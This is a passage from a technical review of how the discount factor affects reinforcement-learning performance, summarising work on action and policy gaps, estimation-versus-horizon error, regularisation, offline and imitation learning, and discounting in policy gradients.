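Hung and colleagues write Δθ for the parameter change that one episode suggests for the first phase. They measure the signal by the squared length of its average and the noise by its variance. Without discounting, the ratio is approximately

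‖E[Δθ]‖² / ( Var[apple points] · C + Var[Δθ without apples] ),

where C does not depend on the rewards. The apples barely affect the numerator, because they are independent of the key and their contributions cancel on average. They do increase the denominator, and once their variance is large, the ratio is inversely proportional to it. Averaging S episodes improves the ratio S-fold, but this uses more data, and there is always a variance large enough to cancel the gain.

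The experiments agree with the formula. Hung and colleagues raised the number of points an apple could give but made many apples, chosen at random, give none. This kept the expected total at 36 points while raising its variance from about 25 to about 360. An agent with a standard recurrent network and γ = 1 learned to fetch the key when the variance was low, but performed steadily worse as the variance rose. Another comparison, with γ = 0.998, separated the effect of the irrelevant rewards' variance from that of their size. When each episode had exactly 36 apples worth 5 points each, the agent learned more slowly than when the apples were worthless. Learning was impaired much more when the number of apples varied at random around the same mean. So 180 irrelevant points do limited harm to learning if the total is predictable. In the setting with the highest variance, four other learning rates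 gave no better results than the default.

Lowering γ does not solve the problem here. The agents made 15 decisions per second, so the apple phase lasted 450 steps. At γ = 0.96, a reward that comes after it keeps about a hundred-millionth of its value. At γ = 0.998 it keeps 41 per cent, but the random apple points have at least as much weight. In another of the tasks, the agent had to find a coloured square in the first phase to pick the matching square in the last. An agent with γ = 0.998 and an external memory solved this when the apples were worth nothing, learned it slowly when each was worth 1 point, and failed when each was worth 5 points, which gives a variance of 630.

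Hung and colleagues proposed a method called Temporal Value Transport to bypass the apple phase. When the agent strongly recalls a memory from much earlier in the episode, the algorithm adds a share of the agent's current value prediction to the reward at the remembered step. For example, when an agent facing the door recalls picking up the key, the algorithm directly rewards the step at which it did so. With this addition, an agent with γ = 0.96 solved both tasks. In Key-to-Door, the variance of its learning target in the first phase was nearly two orders of magnitude lower than that of the undiscounted return. The method relies on the agent recalling the right moments. On three ordinary tasks that did not need the method, the agent performed as well with it as without it on one and somewhat worse on the other two.

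### Action gaps

An agent's choice of action depends less on the size of each action's value than on the differences between the values. The action gap of a state is the difference in value between the best and the second-best action. Farahmand (2011), in *Action-Gap Phenomenon in Reinforcement Learning*, used it to explain why agents often perform almost optimally while their value estimates are still far off. If the gap is large, the best action still has the highest estimate as long as each estimate is off by less than half the gap. If the gap is small, the agent may well pick the wrong action, but the mistake loses little value.

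Farahmand turned this into a bound. The expected loss of an agent that always takes the action with the highest estimate is at most of the order of

(largest estimation error)^(1+ζ),

where ζ ≥ 0 is larger when states with small gaps are rarer. With ζ = 0, a tenth of the error gives a tenth of the loss. With ζ = 1 it gives a hundredth.

The argument that mistakes at small gaps do little harm assumes that the agent is estimating the objective people care about. With an artificial discount factor, a small gap in discounted value can correspond to a large loss in the true objective. In the stay-or-walk corridor at γ = 0.9775, just above the switching point, an agent that stays gives up 90 per cent of the average reward but less than 3 per cent of the discounted value.

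Gaps can also become small because γ is too high. Suppose the agent is in a corridor with a single reward of 1 at the end, and the episode finishes there. If the reward is d steps away, one step in the wrong direction delays it by two steps, so the gap is

γ^d − γ^(d+2) = γ^d · (1−γ²).

For d = 10, the gap is 0.0007 at γ = 0.5, 0.066 at γ = 0.9 and 0.002 at γ = 0.999. It is tiny at γ = 0.5 because the reward is discounted to almost nothing, and at γ = 0.999 because a delay barely changes the reward's discounted value.

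Lehnert, Laroche and van Seijen (2018), in *On Value Function Representation of Long Horizon Problems*, analysed the effect of a high γ. They define the maximal action gap as the difference in value between the best and the *worst* action, in the state where that difference is largest. Suppose that within some set of states the agent can get from any state to any other in at most D steps on average. A bad action then costs it little more than the time to walk back, and the maximal action gap in that set is at most

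(1 − γ^(D+1)) · V_max,

where V_max is the highest optimal value in the set. If V_max stays bounded as γ approaches 1, every gap in the set shrinks to zero, and an approximator may lack the resolution to tell good actions from bad ones. Gaps need not shrink when a choice is irreversible. Lehnert and colleagues give the example of a single choice between a reward and nothing, after which the task is over. The gap there equals the reward at every γ.

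Denis disputes the importance of this result. He proves that V_max stays bounded only if the agent can expect finitely many rewards under every policy. He considers such tasks a rather vacuous class and says they are best treated as undiscounted episodes. His proof usefully narrows the result, but "vacuous" is too harsh, since the class includes tasks where the agent must reach a goal once. Moreover, in the corridor with a single reward, removing the discount makes the gap zero, because a detour then does not reduce the return. When rewards continue forever, the gaps need not vanish, but the values may grow in proportion to the effective horizon. An approximator whose errors grow with the values then still has difficulty resolving the gaps.

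Lehnert and colleagues also measured how varied the optimal value functions can be. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max, the values can be any numbers between 0 and r_max/(1−γ). The Rademacher complexity of this set, which measures how well its members can match random noise, is r_max/(2(1−γ)) and doesn't depend on the number of states. In a fruit-collecting task, neural networks had more difficulty with values for long horizons even though the training data contained the true values, so noisy samples cannot explain this.

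### Policy gaps and pivot states

Denis also objects to the action gap itself, because it measures the value lost by departing from the best policy just once. In the stay-or-walk corridor at γ = 0.9775, staying for one step and then walking loses only 0.0027, whereas staying forever loses 0.121. He therefore defines the policy gap of a policy at a state as the smallest difference in value, at that state, between the policy and any other policy that chooses a different action there. The policy gap of walking at the start of the corridor is 0.121.

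An algorithm such as Q-learning compares single actions, so to choose correctly it has to detect the action gap of 0.0027. If it chooses wrongly and never corrects the mistake, it loses the policy gap of 0.121 in discounted value. In this example, the policy gap equals the action gap times the effective horizon, which is about 44 steps.

A Blackwell optimal policy stays optimal from some discount factor γ* upward, and at γ* its value crosses that of another policy. Denis calls a state a pivot state if the Blackwell optimal policy's policy gap there shrinks to zero as γ approaches γ*. He proves that a pivot state always exists when rewards are non-negative and γ* is above 0. The start of the corridor is one. If an agent's γ is barely above γ*, its optimal policy is the right one, but that policy may beat another by less than whatever error tolerance the designer chose, so a policy within the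 tolerance can still be the wrong one.

Denis tested this with delayed Q-learning on a small task like the corridor, with a minor reward at one end and a large one at the other. Delayed Q-learning guarantees that, with high probability, the agent follows a policy within a chosen tolerance of the discounted optimum on all but a limited number of steps. He computed γ* exactly and ran the algorithm five times with each of two settings.

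| | First setting | Second setting |
|---|---|---|
| Training discount factor | 0.84724541 | 0.85 |
| Tolerance | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Average number of samples | 26 billion | 100 billion |
| Measured policy gap at the pivot state | 0.00046 | 0.0025 |
| Runs that found the Blackwell optimal policy | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |

The first discount factor is less than 10^(−10) above γ*, which is the correct side of the threshold. In all five runs, the agent still ended up collecting the minor reward forever, so its policy was not optimal even for average reward.

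The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of γ, because Denis changed the tolerance along with it. Both gaps are also far smaller than the tolerances, so the wrong policy would have satisfied the guarantee in either setting. The theory therefore doesn't guarantee the five successes at γ = 0.85. In the first setting, γ is so close to γ* that the true gap must be almost zero, so most of the measured 0.00046 is probably estimation error.

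Denis labels the paper as work in progress, and it contains a numerical inconsistency. It gives the distance between 0.85 and the threshold as about 0.015, but the distance calculated from its other figures is about 0.0028. If the smaller number is correct, a tiny increase in γ was enough to go from five failures to five successes, though the tolerance also differed. The experiment illustrates how an accurate algorithm can fail near the threshold, but it provides little evidence about discount factors well above it, where the policy gap is wider. In the stay-or-walk corridor, the gap is 1.6 at γ = 0.98 and 26.6 at γ = 0.99.

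### Gaps of very different sizes

Van Seijen and colleagues tested and rejected the usual explanation for why low discount factors perform poorly in tasks with rare rewards, which is that the gaps are small. Their task is a chain of 50 states with a terminal state at each end. The agent tries to move left or right but sometimes moves the other way, and it receives a reward only on reaching an end. Moving left is optimal in every state at every γ, so there is no horizon error, and any failure must come from learning.

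The learner used features that each cover one, two, three or five neighbouring states. With wider features, an update for one state also changes the estimates of its neighbours. All of these representations could in principle express every value function exactly. To rule out exploration problems, the learner updated every action in every state for up to 110,000 sweeps. It passed only if it preferred moving left in all 50 states.

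When features covered more than one state, performance dropped sharply once γ fell below a critical value, and wider features raised that value. When each state had its own entry, the learner did well at every γ, so tiny values alone did not prevent it from finding the right policy.

Two further experiments tested whether small gaps were why lower discount factors failed. The first multiplied the rewards by 100, which makes every gap 100 times larger. If small gaps were the cause, lower discount factors should have started to work. The second added 100 to every action's value, which leaves the gaps unchanged but makes them much smaller relative to the values. If relative size were the cause, performance should have got worse. Neither change made a significant difference.

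Van Seijen and colleagues concluded that the cause is the difference in gap size from state to state. Suppose for simplicity that moves always succeed and that only the left end of the chain gives a reward. At γ = 0.5, the gap halves with every step away from the reward, so over 48 steps it shrinks by a factor of almost 300 trillion. At γ = 0.99, it shrinks only by a factor of 1.6. They tentatively suggest that the usual training procedure, which minimises the squared error, tends to produce errors of similar size everywhere. At γ = 0.5, an error of 0.001 is harmless next to the reward but far too large at the other end of the chain. When states share features, the learner cannot easily reduce the error in one state without affecting others.

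They measure the unevenness as the standard deviation of the base-10 logarithm of the gap, taken over all states where the gap is not zero. For the simplified chain, this action-gap deviation is about 4.3 at γ = 0.5 and 0.2 at γ = 0.99.

Their remedy is to learn the logarithm of the value. Apart from constants that scale and shift the result, the learner stores

ln(Q + γ^k)

in place of the value estimate Q. In the simplified chain, moving left is worth γ^n and moving right is worth γ^(n+2), where n depends on the state. The logarithms of these two values differ by 2 · ln(1/γ) whatever n is, so the gap is the same almost everywhere. The term γ^k keeps the logarithm finite when Q is zero. It also limits how far the learner can see, because rewards more than about k steps away fade out.

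When outcomes are random, averaging their logarithms would make the estimates too low, because the average of logarithms is lower than the logarithm of the average. The algorithm therefore first takes a small averaging step on the ordinary scale and then a step on the logarithmic scale. Negative values have no logarithm, so it learns gains and losses separately and subtracts the losses from the gains when choosing an action. Van Seijen and colleagues prove that the estimates converge to the same values as in ordinary Q-learning, under similar conditions on the step sizes.

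On the chain, logarithmic Q-learning performed well at every γ and for all feature widths, which supports their explanation. However, it succeeded at low γ even though the mapping evened out the gaps only for gains and not for losses, which fits the explanation less well. They suggest that losses matter less because avoiding a penalty usually takes only short-term planning. In any case, learning can sometimes succeed despite uneven gaps, and the mapping may help in other ways too.

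They also built the method into DQN, an algorithm that trains a deep network to play Atari games. When they tuned both versions on six games, ordinary DQN worked best at γ = 0.99 and the logarithmic version at γ = 0.96. They report that the logarithmic version performed strongly over 55 games at γ = 0.96, but they doubt that a smaller horizon error alone explains this. Much lower discount factors, such as 0.1 and 0.5, gave no improvement. They suspect that settings chosen for ordinary DQN don't suit such low values. They had also done the tuning with an earlier version of the method, which lacked the correction for random outcomes.

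## Limited data: why a lower discount factor can score better

In 2008, Petrik and Scherrer reported in *Biasing Approximate Dynamic Programming with a Lower Discount Factor* that a Tetris program scored five times as high when they trained it with a discount factor below the true one. The true discount factor in Tetris is 1, because a completed line counts the same whenever it comes. The program learned by approximate value iteration, which repeats the Bellman update but stores only an approximation of the values, in this case a function of some standard features of the board. They trained it ten times with each of several discount factors from 0.8 to 1 and measured the lines it removed per game, without discounting. It removed about 4,000 lines when trained with γ = 1 and a little over 20,000 when trained with γ between 0.84 and 0.88. The best programs of this type at the time removed about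 6,000.

The better programs had an effective horizon of only six to eight pieces. A piece has four squares and a row has ten, so a line takes 2.5 pieces on average, and a game of 20,000 lines lasts about 50,000 pieces. With exact values, no other discount factor could have done better than γ = 1, because the true objective is undiscounted. So the low discount factor must have reduced estimation error by more than the horizon error it added.

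### Two parts of the loss

The total loss is the difference in value, measured with γ_true, between the best policy for γ_true and the policy that the agent learned with γ. Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues (2015), in *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy*, bound it by the sum of a horizon term and an estimation term. If all rewards lie between 0 and r_max and γ is no higher than γ_true, the horizon term is at most

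(γ_true − γ) · r_max / ((1−γ)(1−γ_true)).

This is r_max times the difference between the two effective horizons. In the stay-or-walk corridor with γ_true = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, the horizons are 100 and 20 steps, so the bound is 80. The actual loss at the start of the corridor is about 26.6, because at γ_true walking is worth 36.6 and staying is worth 10.

One reason for the difference is that neither of these two papers applies the formula to the horizon error itself. Each compares a different pair of values:

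| | Values compared | Start of the corridor | Far end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual horizon error | best policy for γ_true and best policy for γ, both valued at γ_true | 36.6 − 10 = 26.6 | 100 − 100 = 0 |
| Jiang and colleagues | best policy for γ_true, valued at γ_true and again at γ | 36.6 − 0.1 = 36.5 | 100 − 20 = 80 |
| Petrik and Scherrer | best policy for γ_true valued at γ_true, and best policy for γ valued at γ | 36.6 − 2.0 = 34.6 | 100 − 20 = 80 |

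At the far end of the corridor, the agent collects 1 per step whichever discount factor it uses, so it loses no reward by using the lower one. But the value of those rewards falls from 100 to 20 when γ falls from 0.99 to 0.95. The bound must cover every state, so it cannot be lower than this difference of 80. It is exact for the change in value, which can be large even where the policy stays the same.

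The estimation term compares the best policy for γ with the learned policy, both valued at γ. Because rewards are non-negative, valuing the learned policy at γ instead of γ_true cannot raise its value, so the sum of the two terms is still an upper limit on the loss. The horizon term does not depend on the amount of data.

Lefebvre and Durand (2025), in *On Shallow Planning Under Partial Observability*, do compare different policies at the same discount factor. They evaluate every policy at a Blackwell discount factor, and they call the horizon error "bias" and the estimation error "variance". At the lowest Blackwell discount factor, their bias at the start of the corridor is zero for the same reason that Denis's Blackwell regret is zero.

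If the true objective is total or average reward, γ_true is 1 and the bound is infinite. Petrik and Scherrer therefore treat Tetris as a discounted task with γ_true just below 1, high enough that the optimal policy stays the same.

### Fewer policies that could be optimal

Jiang and colleagues study an agent that estimates the transition probabilities from data and then acts as if its estimates were correct. A small example shows how this goes wrong. Action A gives an immediate reward of 1, and action B gives none. Each action then leads either to a rich state, which gives a reward of 1 per step forever, or to an empty state, which gives none. The agent has seen ten outcomes of each action.

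Suppose both actions really lead to the rich state half the time, so that A is better by exactly 1. At γ = 0.99, reaching the rich state is worth 99, so even one more visit from B than from A in the ten trials outweighs A's immediate reward. This happens 41 per cent of the time, and the agent then wrongly picks B. At γ = 0.5, reaching the rich state is worth only 1, so no set of observations could make B look better than A.

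Now suppose instead that B actually leads to the rich state 60 per cent of the time. With γ_true = 0.99, B is better by 8.9. The agent with γ = 0.99 picks B 59 per cent of the time and loses 3.6 on average. The agent with γ = 0.5 always picks A and loses 8.9, however much data it has. The low discount factor hurts here because the long-term difference it suppresses is real, though it helps when such differences are mostly noise.

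Jiang and colleagues prove a general version of the first half of this example. They fix the states, actions and rewards and count the policies that would be optimal under at least one set of transition probabilities. At γ = 0, the only such policy takes the action with the highest immediate reward in every state, assuming no ties. Raising γ can add policies to this set but never removes any. Close to γ = 1, with |S| states and |A| actions, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, unless the agent can collect the same maximum reward in every state. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 of 1,024.

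Raising the discount factor never removes a policy from the set, because slowing the task down can offset the increase. Take a task in which some policy is optimal at γ = 0.95, and change it so that at every step the agent stays where it is with probability 0.81 and otherwise moves as before. At γ = 0.99, every policy in the slower task is worth five times as much as in the original task at γ = 0.95, so the same policy is optimal.

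Choosing a policy from a large set with little data invites overfitting: among many candidates, some will look good only because of chance features of the sample. The estimation term in the bound is

(2·r_max / (1−γ)²) · √( ln(2·|S|·|A|·|Π| / δ) / (2n) ),

where |Π| is the number of policies in the set, n is the number of observations of each action in each state, and the bound holds with probability at least 1−δ. One factor of 1/(1−γ) comes from the size of the values, which can be as large as r_max/(1−γ), and the other comes from one-step errors adding up over the effective horizon. The logarithm is the price of requiring the estimates to be accurate for all the policies at once.

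The number of policies affects this formula less than the explanation suggests. With 10 states, 2 actions and δ = 0.05, going from 1 policy to all 1,024 multiplies the term by 1.4, while raising γ from 0 to 0.95 multiplies it by 400 through the factor 1/(1−γ)² alone. In small tasks, then, a low γ reduces the term mainly because errors accumulate over fewer steps.

### Tests on random tasks

Jiang and colleagues tested the theory on 1,000 randomly generated tasks with 10 states and 2 actions, and judged policies with γ_true = 0.99. Each action could lead to 5 of the 10 states. The average rewards were random numbers between 0 and 1, and the agent saw them with a little added noise. For each task, they generated 1,000 datasets of each size (5, 10, 20 or 50 random trajectories of 10 steps). The agent estimated both rewards and transitions from one dataset, then computed the exact optimal policy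 of its estimated model with γ set to 0, 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9 or 0.99.

On a typical task, the loss was U-shaped in the discount factor γ, with its minimum well below 0.99. The best γ rose with the amount of data in almost every task, but its average over all tasks stayed between about 0.4 and 0.65. A related test with known rewards showed the usual signs of overfitting. As γ rose, the policy's value in the agent's model kept improving, while its value in the real task improved and then got worse.

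These tasks favor low discount factors. Each action can lead to half of all states, so the agent can soon recover from a bad move, and no task involves anything like a 100-step walk to a larger reward.

A search experiment in the same paper is closer to a task with long-term consequences. It used UCT, a planning method that simulates many possible futures from the current state. The simulator was accurate, but the agent could run only a limited number of simulations before each move. On RockSample, a benchmark in which a robot looks for valuable rocks, episodes lasted hundreds of steps, and the score was the total reward per episode. The tested search depths went up to about 20 steps. With 5,000, 20,000 or 100,000 simulations, the best depth was always intermediate, and it increased with the number of simulations.

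### Inexact values in Tetris

The estimation error in the Tetris study came mainly from the board features, which could not represent the values exactly, and not from a small dataset. Petrik and Scherrer therefore needed another estimation term. They assumed that each update adds an error of up to ε · r_max/(1−γ). The standard theory then limits the loss from approximation to

2γ · ε · r_max / (1−γ)³.

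As γ decreases, the estimation error term can fall by much more than the horizon term rises. For γ_true = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, their sum is smallest at a γ slightly below 0.8.

They did not think this fully explained their result. For any given task, the true approximation error grows no faster than a constant times 1/(1−γ), so the standard bound is far too high when γ is close to 1. They estimate that it could overstate the error by a factor of 1,000 for a version of blackjack with a discount factor of 0.999. When the approximation error grows no faster than the horizon term, lowering γ is no longer automatically better.

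Their second explanation relies on the sparse rewards in Tetris. Lines come once every 2.5 pieces on average, but approximation errors enter at every step, so heavier discounting removes more error than reward. This is plausible, but the resulting bound is still weak. If the true factor is 0.99, the bound predicts a benefit from going down to 0.89 or below only when ε is at least 0.4. On their scale, assigning the same value to every position gives an ε of 0.5. The analysis would therefore have predicted the improvement only for features hardly better than none, and the program that removed 20,000 lines surely used better ones.

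### Discounting as regularisation

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, found an exact equivalence for temporal-difference (TD) learning, the basic form of bootstrapping. After moving from s to s′ and receiving reward r, the learner changes its estimate V(s) in proportion to the error r + γV(s′) − V(s). This error can be rewritten as

(γ/γ_true) · [ (γ_true/γ)·r + γ_true·V(s′) − V(s) − ((γ_true−γ)/γ)·V(s) ].

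The first three terms in the brackets form the ordinary error for γ_true with slightly larger rewards. The last one pulls the estimate towards zero, exactly as if the designer had added the penalty

λ · V(s)², with λ = (γ_true−γ)/(2γ).

So a learner with the lower γ produces exactly the same sequence of estimates as one that uses γ_true with larger rewards, a smaller step size and this penalty. For γ_true = 0.99, λ is about 0.02 when γ = 0.95 and 0.49 when γ = 0.5. Amit and colleagues prove similar results for several related methods, including SARSA, which learns the values of actions.

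Adding a penalty of this kind is called regularisation, a standard machine learning technique that keeps a model from fitting noise by discouraging large estimates. The equivalence explains why a lower γ can help when data is scarce, but it doesn't reduce the horizon error. In the corridor, the penalty on large values most affects walking, the better policy. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 shrinks the value of walking from 36.6 to 0.12 and the value of staying from 10 to 2.

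The penalty also depends on the data. Each visit to a state applies it once, so it acts weakly on rarely visited states and not at all on states that the data never reach. Amit and colleagues therefore expected a lower γ to help less when the data are spread unevenly. They tested this on 1,000 random tasks on a 4 × 4 grid, where the learner had to estimate the values of a fixed policy at γ_true = 0.99. A lower γ helped most with small datasets and when the data covered the states almost evenly. It also helped more when the process mixed slowly, meaning that it took a long time to settle into its long-run pattern of visits. (One remark in their discussion of earlier work has this the other way round, but the experiment and their conclusions agree on slow mixing.)

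Amit and colleagues cite a 2001 result by Kakade that discounting distorts average reward less when a task mixes fast. So in slowly mixing tasks, where a lower discount factor can greatly reduce estimation error, the risk of horizon error can also be large. Their experiment measured the accuracy of value estimates, so it doesn't show which effect would matter more for choosing actions.

Ordinary L2 regularisation, which penalises the squared parameters of the value function, worked about as well as a lower γ on the grid. In a test of policy improvement, using both together gave better results. The two differed more in simulated robot tasks. There, Amit and colleagues trained a deep network on at most 200,000 steps and scored the final policies by undiscounted reward. With 200,000 steps a γ of around 0.99 was best, and with fewer steps lower values generally did better. L2 regularisation sometimes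 helped less than a lower γ and sometimes more, especially with the least data. A designer can therefore sometimes get similar gains by keeping γ at γ_true and regularising in another way.

### Hidden information

An agent that cannot see the full state may have less to gain from looking far ahead. Lefebvre and Durand approach this through two properties of a task. Its action variation, δ, measures how much the choice of action can change the probabilities of the next state, from 0 (not at all) to 2 (completely). Its value variation, κ, is the largest difference in value between two states under the optimal policy for γ. Building on work by Jiang, Singh and Tewari, they bound the horizon error by

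(δ/2) · κ · (γ_B − γ) / [ (1−γ_B) · (1 − γ_B·(1−δ/2)) ],

where γ_B is the Blackwell discount factor, and they count only those states in δ where the policies for γ and γ_B disagree. If actions don't affect the next state, the bound is zero and the agent may as well maximise its immediate reward. In a deterministic task such as the corridor, however, δ is 2. Setting γ_B to 0.99 and γ to 0.95 there gives nearly 80 again, so the extra information about the task hardly helps.

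They then prove that hiding information can only lower the action variation. To see the effect on the discount factor, they generated 10,000 random tasks with 10 states and merged states so that the agent had only 8, 6, 4, 2 or 1 distinct observations. With fewer observations, the Blackwell factor tended to be lower and the loss from using a short horizon was smaller, and with a single observation γ = 0 was optimal.

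These losses are relative to the best policy available to an agent with the same limited view. An agent that can't tell any states apart loses no ability to plan by being myopic, but it may still do much worse than one that observes the full state. A lower Blackwell factor means only that a low γ does less harm. A low γ does better only if it also reduces the estimation error.

Lefebvre and Durand ran an experiment in CartPole, where a learning agent balances a pole on a moving cart and earns 1 per step for up to 500 steps. They trained ten agents for each combination of five discount factors from 0 to 0.98 and three levels of sensor noise, and tested each agent on 100 episodes. Without noise, γ = 0.98 scored highest. With noise of standard deviation 0.1, a lower factor could do better, and with a standard deviation of 1, no agent learned the task. Lefebvre and Durand attribute the result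 at moderate noise to a smaller horizon error, but noisy sensors also make learning harder, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

### Learning from a fixed dataset

In offline reinforcement learning the agent learns only from recorded data, so if it overestimates an action that the data rarely show, it cannot try the action and discover the mistake. Most offline methods are therefore pessimistic about poorly covered actions. Hu, Yang and colleagues (2022), in *On the Role of Discount Factor in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, prove that a lower discount factor is itself a form of pessimism. Training with γ = (1−ε)·γ_true gives the policy that performs best if, at every step, the agent has a chance ε of landing in whichever state is worst for it. For γ_true = 0.99 and γ = 0.95, ε is about 4 per cent.

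The reason is much the same as for the random shutdowns that justify inherent discounting. The worst case after a jump is the same wherever the agent is, so the jumps add the same amount to every state's value. Only the rewards before the first jump distinguish one action from another, and their weights shrink by a further factor of 1−ε per step. This pessimism applies equally to every action, whether it appears in the data often or never. Hu and colleagues call it coarse and report that it performs worse than the best methods designed for offline learning.

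When the method is already pessimistic, they use the same horizon term as Jiang and colleagues and an estimation term that grows as the dataset shrinks or covers the good policy less well. To test this, they trained three offline methods on simulated walking and running robots. Each dataset had 50 trajectories from a moderately good policy and up to 100 fragments of random behaviour. The table shows scores averaged over three runs, on a scale from roughly 0 to 100, first with γ = 0.99 and then with a lower γ (0.9 for BCQ and COMBO on Hopper, 0.95 otherwise).

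| Robot and number of random fragments | BCQ | TD3+BC | COMBO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker2d, 0 | 59.6 → 51.5 | 62.0 → 52.2 | 26.1 → 65.5 |
| Walker2d, 100 | 18.6 → 52.1 | 2.1 → 46.6 | 13.3 → 70.7 |
| Hopper, 0 | 52.8 → 40.3 | 52.5 → 51.0 | 1.5 → 53.5 |
| Hopper, 100 | 1.0 → 41.6 | 1.5 → 46.3 | 1.3 → 52.3 |
| HalfCheetah, 0 | 40.2 → 42.1 | 45.3 → 46.9 | 32.6 → 27.6 |
| HalfCheetah, 100 | 35.4 → 36.4 | 47.3 → 46.1 | 30.0 → 29.3 |

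When the datasets with 10 and 50 fragments are included, the lower γ scored higher in 24 of 36 comparisons. The big gains all came in cases where the method did badly at γ = 0.99, often learning almost nothing. Where BCQ and TD3+BC already worked well on Walker2d and Hopper, the lower γ reduced their scores by up to 15 points. On HalfCheetah, it made little difference to these two methods and always made COMBO worse. The lower γ therefore seems to protect against failed training more than it provides a steady gain from less overfitting.

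Hu and colleagues also varied the number of good trajectories from 0 to 1,000 and found that the best γ for TD3+BC rose as the number increased. For large datasets they recommend a higher discount factor, unless the method has no other source of pessimism. They tested that exception with SAC-N, which adds an ensemble of value networks to the general-purpose algorithm SAC, and used no other offline regularisation. Lowering γ from 0.99 to 0.95 raised SAC-N's score from 3.6 to 97.1 on recordings of an expert robot hand turning a pen. When the task was to move a ball with the same hand, SAC-N scored about zero at both values.

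### Imitation and inferred rewards

Imitation learning replaces the reward with recordings of an expert. Ahn, Shim and Lee (2024), in *Offline Imitation Learning by Controlling the Effective Planning Horizon*, study methods that try to match the expert's states and actions using a few expert trajectories and a larger set of worse ones. Their bound on the loss has one term that grows as γ moves away from γ_true and another, for errors in the estimated transitions, that grows with γ, so a lower γ ought to help.

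When Ahn and colleagues lowered γ in two existing methods, DemoDICE and SMODICE, performance on Hopper got steadily worse. The cause was a mismatch in how these methods count visits, not a fault in the theory. They match a discounted count of the agent's visits, where step t has weight γ^t, to a count of the expert's visits in which every step has the same weight. At γ = 0.95, the hundredth step has less than 1 per cent of the first step's weight in the agent's count, but the same weight in the expert's. Some policy may not exist that makes the two counts agree, and the discrepancy grows as γ falls. Ahn and colleagues corrected this by changing how the methods sample their starting states. They report that the corrected method, with a tuned γ, outperformed earlier ones that used explicit regularisation. A designer who lowers γ in an existing program therefore has to check that every part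 of it uses the same discounting.

In inverse reinforcement learning, the agent tries to infer an expert's reward function from the expert's behaviour. Xu, Doshi-Velez and Hsu (2023) argue in *On the Effective Horizon of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the agent should infer the discount factor too, and that with few demonstrations the best choice may be lower than the expert's own. Their bound has the same horizon term, but in the estimation term n is the number of states that the demonstrations cover, and the policy count runs over possible rewards instead of possible transitions.

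That count requires a restriction on the reward functions, because every policy is optimal for some reward function. Xu and colleagues assume that in each state one particular action always has the highest immediate reward, which is a strong assumption about rewards that the agent doesn't know. The estimation term also stays positive when the demonstrations cover every state, even though the agent then knows the expert's deterministic policy completely. Xu and colleagues extended two established algorithms to choose the reward and the discount factor together, and report that tests on four tasks supported the analysis.

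### Choosing γ in practice

The designer has to raise the discount factor as the dataset grows, because more data cannot remove the horizon error, and a value that was right for a small dataset can become the main source of loss.

The bounds give little help in deciding when a lower discount factor will score better. Hu and colleagues describe the horizon bound as "usually very loose in practice", and Petrik and Scherrer say much the same of the bounds at the centre of their analysis. The bound of Jiang and colleagues can be calculated for 10 states, 2 actions, γ_true = 0.99, r_max = 1 and δ = 0.05, counting all 1,024 policies at every γ for simplicity. The sum of its two terms is then smallest at an effective horizon of about √(n/109) steps, where n is the number of observations of every action in every state. If n is below 109, the minimum is at γ = 0. Yet in their random tasks, the agent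 had 2.5 to 25 observations per action and state on average, and the best factors averaged 0.4 or more.

With 10,900 observations, the bound is smallest at γ = 0.9, where the horizon term is 90 and the estimation term is 5. It therefore guarantees a loss of at most 95, while the largest possible loss in such a task is 100.

Jiang and colleagues suggest choosing γ by cross-validation instead. They split the data into three parts, computed a policy for each candidate γ from two of them, and evaluated it with γ_true in a model built from the third. Across 10,000 random tasks, the method performed nearly as well as the best fixed discount factor at every dataset size. It has its own bias, because a model built from little data is less random than the real task, which can make a myopic policy look better than it is. Evaluating with γ_true is essential because scoring each policy with the γ that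 produced it would hide the horizon error.

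## Policy-gradient methods that use two discount factors

The learners described so far each use a single training discount factor, but many policy-gradient programs use two. They discount future rewards when estimating an action's value, but they don't discount the resulting policy updates, which amounts to a factor of 1. These updates match neither the discounted objective nor the undiscounted one.

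### Where the discounting enters

Policy-gradient methods change the policy's parameters θ in the direction of the objective's gradient, which raises the objective fastest. Most current versions are actor-critic methods, which learn both a policy (the actor) and a function that estimates future reward (the critic).

Suppose the objective is the discounted return from the start of an episode, J_γ = E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …]. The policy gradient theorem then gives

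∇J_γ = E[ Σ_t γ^t · ψ(s_t, a_t) · Q_γ(s_t, a_t) ].

Here Q_γ(s, a) is the expected discounted reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards, and ψ(s, a) is the gradient of ln π(a | s), the parameter change that makes the action more likely. The discount factor inside Q_γ discounts each later reward by the time since the action. The outer γ^t accounts for the time before the action, because the objective discounts rewards from the start of the episode.

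Most programs leave out the outer factor:

| Update | Weight at step t | Action values |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient of the discounted return | γ^t | Q_γ |
| Gradient of the total reward | 1 | Q₁ |
| Usual implementation | 1 | Q_γ |

*A Deeper Look at Discounting Mismatch in Actor-Critic Algorithms* (Zhang, Laroche and colleagues, 2022) uses separate symbols for the discount factor's three roles: γ for the objective, γ_C for the critic and γ_A for the actor's updates. In theory all three should be equal, but in practice γ_C is below 1 and γ_A is 1.

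Engineers have a good reason to drop the weight γ^t. The simulated robot tasks common in research last up to 1,000 steps, and γ is usually 0.99. With γ^t in place, the second half of a full episode would get less than 1 per cent of the total weight, so the agent would learn almost nothing from it. Tang, Rowland and colleagues (2021) explain in *Taylor Expansions of Discount Factors* that people drop γ^t because the discounted objective gives later rewards far less weight than the total reward they care about does.

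Few papers mention that they omit the outer weight. *On the Convergence of Discounted Policy Gradient Methods* (2022) notes that researchers have often mistaken the usual update for the gradient of the discounted objective. In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?*, Nota and Thomas (2019) checked the eight policy-gradient algorithms in a popular software library, including the widely used proximal policy optimization (PPO). All eight left out the outer weight. Only one of the eight papers describing these algorithms pointed this out, and two gave an incorrect formula for the gradient.

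### An update with no objective behind it

Philip Thomas showed in 2014 that the usual update is not the gradient of the discounted objective, but he left open whether it was the gradient of some other function. Nota and Thomas later proved that in general it is not the gradient of any function.

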